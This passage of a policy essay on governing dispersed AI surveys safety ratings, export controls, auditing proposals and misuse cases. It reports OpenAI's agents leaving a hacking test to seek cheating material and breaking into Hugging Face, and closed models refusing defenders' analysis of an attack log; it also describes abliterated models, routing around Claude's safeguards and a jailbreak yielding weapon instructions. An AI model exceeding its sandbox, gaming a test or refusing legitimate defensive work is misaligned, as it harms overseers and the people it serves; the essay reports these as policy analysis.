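Companies under the same law also behave differently. The best-known comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. For the July 2025 edition, staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety plans and information sharing. Outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

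Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek got Fs. The method rewards companies that publish a lot, whether or not they follow what they publish. An average can also hide a serious failing, since an A in one area and an F in another come to a C. The index covers only large developers, and no comparable rating exists for small firms that fine-tune models or for cities.

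Özcan and colleagues give examples of the gap between policy and practice. Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. People allegedly used earlier Meta models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it. One company can also freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Hosting sites set their own terms, which vary with the kind of harm. Hugging Face usually lets uploaders decide whether people must identify themselves or wait for approval before downloading a model. It appears to tolerate models altered to stop refusing requests, since it hosts thousands of these "abliterated" models. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. These companies had leverage because Civitai needed to charge its users,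 and they would have less over a volunteer site that only distributes files.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Journalists can easily follow up by asking each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, but no one could do the same with thousands of resellers.

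Comparing the texts of rules, even binding ones, does not show how many people obey them. In the FATF's review of money-laundering rules, most countries had satisfactory laws, but almost none did well at getting private firms to prevent the crime. There is less evidence on AI laws because they are newer. For the first year of the EU's rules on AI models, the Commission said it would treat companies that had signed the code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not fully carried it out. Its power to fine developers began only in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

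The size of a penalty also does not reliably predict its effect. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a safety plan and far less for the largest. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether either fine deters violations depends on regulators detecting them, and regulators have no list of the firms that fine-tune models.

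### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer should have to show that a model is safe before publishing its weights. Less dangerous models could be fully open, while access to others would be more restricted. De Gregorio would restrict particular capabilities instead of whole models. A developer might publish most of a model but require identity checks for the parts most useful for hacking, though De Gregorio admits this is technically difficult.

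The main objection is the unilateralist's curse. Holders can use whatever the most permissive developer publishes, so the scheme depends on nearly every capable developer taking part.

A compulsory version could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. These might include narrow criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court, which would make it harder for officials to suppress a model just because they dislike it.

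### Private auditors

Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary. The private body would check that a participating developer met a heightened standard of care, and the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Several bodies would compete on price and technical methods, under government supervision. Ball thinks they could adapt faster than a single regulator, and he includes safeguards meant to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

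In California, an early version of the bill SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits, and another bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

The main objection is that an auditor paid by the companies it certifies has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. Legal protection also makes a mistaken certificate more harmful, because victims may be unable to recover money from the one party that could pay.

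The bargain would attract few small firms. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment would value full protection at about $10 million a year. A reseller with the same 1% chance but only $200,000 in assets can't pay more than it owns, so it would value protection at no more than $2,000 a year, which is unlikely to cover an audit. Ball designed the scheme for frontier developers and acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often can't feasibly monitor users.

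### Export controls on weights and services

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can act against a hosted model. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the order came in a private letter and was apparently prompted by concern that people could bypass Fable's safeguards.

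Access to Fable returned on July 1 with additional protections, while Mythos was still restricted to approved American institutions that month. In mid-June, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no government could have switched off in the same way.

The order upset allies. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports President Macron's warning that an American off switch would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. A foreign hospital or small firm that fears losing access has good reason to download a Chinese model instead. Controls on services could push users towards models that nobody supervises. The legal basis is also disputed, because the user of a hosted model never receives the weights.

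China's proposed rules do the reverse, restricting weights more than services. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require licences to export the core technology of large models, including weights that are not already public. The draft would cover models that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights), or rank in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover access through websites and apps.

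The parameter test covers models that compute thresholds miss. Kimi K3 is well over the two-trillion-parameter limit but uses under 4% of its weights at any one step, so its training compute is low for its size. ChinaTalk warns that developers could respond by designing models just below the limit. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but vague, since rankings differ and the draft doesn't specify which ones count.

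China's planned controls would ban outright the export of AI systems with high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences or copying themselves, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. China's commerce ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

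The draft might change little for open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final, and it offers automatic licences for exports of open-source AI. Colville thinks the central question is whether these licences will be simple paperwork or a new means of control. The public consultation ran until November 15, but companies have had to register covered exports since the day of the announcement. If officials started refusing licences, the 20-person firm could keep the Chinese model it already had but might not get the next one.

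### Cooperation between the United States and China

Most leading models come from the United States and China, and neither government wants terrorists or criminals to use them. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan suggests three forms of cooperation. The two governments could agree on common limits for AI answers about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons, so that someone refused by an American service could not get the answer from a Chinese one. They could share information about people who attempt misuse. They could set up a hotline in case a private group disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other.

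Sharing information about banned users would help hosting services for the same reason it helps DNA suppliers. It would also tell a rival government what American or Chinese companies know about their customers, and each side might suspect the other of using the channel to spy. In a response to Chan, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian favours starting with small steps, such as parallel safeguards for chemical and biological questions and limited exchanges between technical experts. These require less trust and can continue while the two countries compete elsewhere.

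Zheng Lefeng, another of Chan's respondents, objects that a bilateral agreement would not be enough, because malicious users can move to whichever system has the weakest rules. He wants the two countries to take any common limits to the United Nations and build a wider agreement there. Nuclear non-proliferation worked partly because governments controlled scarce materials and took responsibility for the companies and people on their territory. A government that joined a wider AI agreement could take responsibility for its developers and hosting services much more easily than for residents who had already downloaded a model.

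## Cases of misuse, enforcement and defence

Any limit on AI use, whether two superpowers agree on it or one city sets it, depends on somebody noticing when people break it. In the best-documented cases, those who noticed were victims, security teams or companies watching their own customers.

### Fake nude images

A "nudify" service takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude, usually for a fee. Many of these services run open-weight image models fine-tuned on pornography, so starting one takes little money or skill. Schoolchildren use them on classmates. In 2024 a Beverly Hills school expelled five pupils over fake nudes of 16 girls, and a Spanish court sentenced 15 children to a year's probation in a similar case. The tool the Spanish children used was still easy to find online, according to ABC17 News' *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes*.

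In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, filed a lawsuit over 16 websites that generate non-consensual deepfake porn, targeting the services instead of their users. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Victims can rarely bring such a case themselves because the images carry no mark of the site that made them, as Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

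The operators hid their identities but still needed customers to find and pay them. Chiu's office tracked some operators by contacting the search and payment companies they relied on, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

By June 2, 2025, ten sites that created nonconsensual deepfake pornography had shut down. One operator, Briver LLC, had accepted a $100,000 penalty and a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). For a site earning $500,000 a year, the penalty would be about ten weeks' revenue, so the ban probably matters more.

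Chiu later told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that his office had served eight defendants and settled with two. He expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three others. By then, 11 sites had closed. Meré told NBC Bay Area, in a report the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the sites no longer existed. But Chiu said they had shut down "at least in California", which could mean that some only block Californian visitors and still serve everyone else.

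Independent traffic counts don't show whether the lawsuit reduced the supply of fake nudes or moved it elsewhere. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 such sites in September 2023. In July 2025, Indicator reported that 85 sites had averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous six months. The fall may only reflect a difference in method, and most of those six months came before the Briver settlement. The larger number of sites suggests that new ones open easily, but Indicator may have searched harder.

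Indicator also found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the 85 sites, and that 54 used Google's sign-in system. These companies could make the trade much less convenient without knowing who runs the sites. App stores have similar power. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 47 nudify apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. The two companies then removed dozens of them.

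Some of the supply comes from large companies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. xAI restricted the feature within weeks, under pressure from several governments, which had to deal with one company rather than 85 sites.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them quickly, but it doesn't ban the tools used to make them. The EU's new ban covers the tools, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured the results. A similar US ban might face a constitutional challenge. Lawyers cited in Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) warned that even Chiu's lawsuit could raise wider First Amendment disputes.

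Closures may help even if most of the supply moves, because a 13-year-old acting on impulse might give up when the first few search results no longer work. They wouldn't affect someone who runs an image model at home.

### Biological research on Claude

Anthropic could observe the people involved much more closely in the five biological cases it disclosed in September 2026. One was the blocked grant application that led investigators to a reseller platform. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

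The filters did less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox for a reseller's customer. The application focused on weakening a virus, and the classifier let it through. Two researchers working on toxins also met few obstacles, because Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules that might become medicines. One of the two told Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the substances were.

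None of this proves that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, which protects them but also prevents outsiders from checking the account. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publish. WDBO notes that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it sells the kind of supervised access that such cases seem to justify.

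Anthropic could find these cases because it ran the service, and its staff could study whole projects instead of single questions. When they searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, they found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

If the same researchers had used a downloaded model, only they would have had a record of the conversations. A colleague or funder might have worried about the experiments but would probably not have known that AI helped to plan them.

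Providers of hosted models also cannot see everything. The reseller platform sent requests under an arrangement in which the provider keeps no customer data. Its developer later wrote a test that failed whenever a sensitive biology question reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Another company may be able to see those questions if it hosts the permissive model, but if the reseller runs the model itself, Anthropic's investigators cannot trace them any further.

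### Fake accounts and copied abilities

Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities through a supervised service. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

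The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. They stood out as a group because hundreds of them sent variations of the same prompts aimed at the same narrow skills. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

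None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation in February. Anthropic has since accused more companies and published larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
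| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic also claims that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

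China's government has answered more directly, though it was responding to American claims about Kimi K3, not to Anthropic's February post. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the technology researcher Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of people's conversations with Claude.

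Anthropic's account records, if accurate, are good evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much any model learned from them. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of a 30-trillion-token training run. That could still matter a good deal, because developers can use such data late in training to teach particular skills. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers thought the claims about that model lacked evidence, and that some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

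Whether to call this theft is also disputed. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit it, but Fortune (2026) describes the line between theft and standard industry practice as unclear. Music publishers are suing Anthropic itself, accusing it of training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic argues its training was fair use.

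For dispersed AI, where a copied ability ends up matters more than how the law classifies the copying. Most of the accused companies publish their model weights, so a skill that Anthropic can filter and withdraw in its own models may reappear in published weights, which nobody can recall. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers reportedly tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable. They gave up because of its safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

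If only one provider guards against copying, the copiers may therefore just move to another, as a determined buyer refused by one DNA supplier goes to the next. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about copying attempts, although Anthropic believes antitrust rules make this harder.

### The Hugging Face investigation

GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was useful to a defender when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the intrusion partly because it was using language models to sort its security alerts.

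Its investigators then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked their requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

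During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and looked for material that would help them cheat. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact. In this case, an open-weight model helped to deal with a danger that came from a frontier developer.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but OpenAI's confirmation makes its account more credible. The account is good evidence that a privately run model can help when a filter can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. However, Hugging Face has security staff and plenty of computing power. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a smaller victim could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that four small desktop machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2, but didn't describe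 any test.

Hugging Face does not regard the incident as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Developers of closed models could also approve trusted defenders in advance and relax the filters for them, but this would help only companies that had applied before an attack.

The industry is divided over how open-weight models affect defence. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing partly that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed a related claim, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

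### Private models in criminal cases

When someone commits a crime with a model on their own computer, the evidence tends to surface elsewhere. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children. Instagram, not an AI company, reported his account after he allegedly sent images to a 15-year-old boy, and investigators then examined his computer. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the count of privately possessing the images on constitutional grounds but let other charges stand.

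Hackers have also used an open-weight model in a real campaign. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate its commands, and linked the malware with moderate confidence to a Russian state group. But the malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosting service, so Hugging Face could in principle have noticed and blocked the requests.

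Anthropic's September disclosures include a surveillance system in Mali that runs on local models. A consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build software that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can write an intelligence file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from that part of the program.

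Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but this didn't affect the finished system, which runs on the intelligence service's own premises. Anthropic learned of the system only because the consultant had used Claude to program it. The case is a fairly direct example of a public body using local AI beyond a developer's control, although no court has tested Anthropic's version of events and no crime has been confirmed.

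Security researchers can show what private models can do before a crime occurs. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to ignore its restrictions. CBS News reports that the model then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. The test is evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the instructions would work or whether anyone has misused the model this way.

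### Who can report misuse

Most published reports of AI misuse come from companies that can see what their users do. Suppose people misuse hosted models and private models 1,000 times each in a year. If companies detect and publish 20% of the hosted cases, and 1% of the private cases come to light, the public sees 200 reports about hosted models and ten about private ones. Private models then look 20 times safer, although people misuse both equally often.

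Even a complete absence of reported misuse of private models would be weak evidence that none had occurred, just as a clean record is weak evidence when an authority misses most breaches. At a 1% detection rate, 100 independent incidents in a year would have a 37% chance of producing no reports.

The victim of an attack often can't tell what kind of model the attacker used. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it didn't know whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It found out because OpenAI recognised its own models' activity. A private group doesn't have the same reason to come forward.

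A lack of reported cases is better evidence about some harms than others. Fake nudes reach their victims whichever model produced them, and a successful attack with a pathogen would be hard to miss. The absence of any known AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is therefore decent evidence that no private holder of a model has carried one out, but very poor evidence about people who have tried and failed or are still planning. Providers of hosted models can catch people at the planning stage.

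The bias also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of misuse, so Claude appears in many of them, while a company that looked less carefully would have less to report. Anthropic chooses its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and includes attempts that its filters blocked. If the holder of a private model has kept any filter, the attempts it blocks leave no public record.

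Police could reduce the bias by starting from crimes instead of AI services. If they recorded which models they found on computers seized in, say, 500 fraud investigations, they could compare hosted and private use without relying on AI companies' reports. The sample would still leave out criminals who were never caught, and those who use AI well may be harder to catch.
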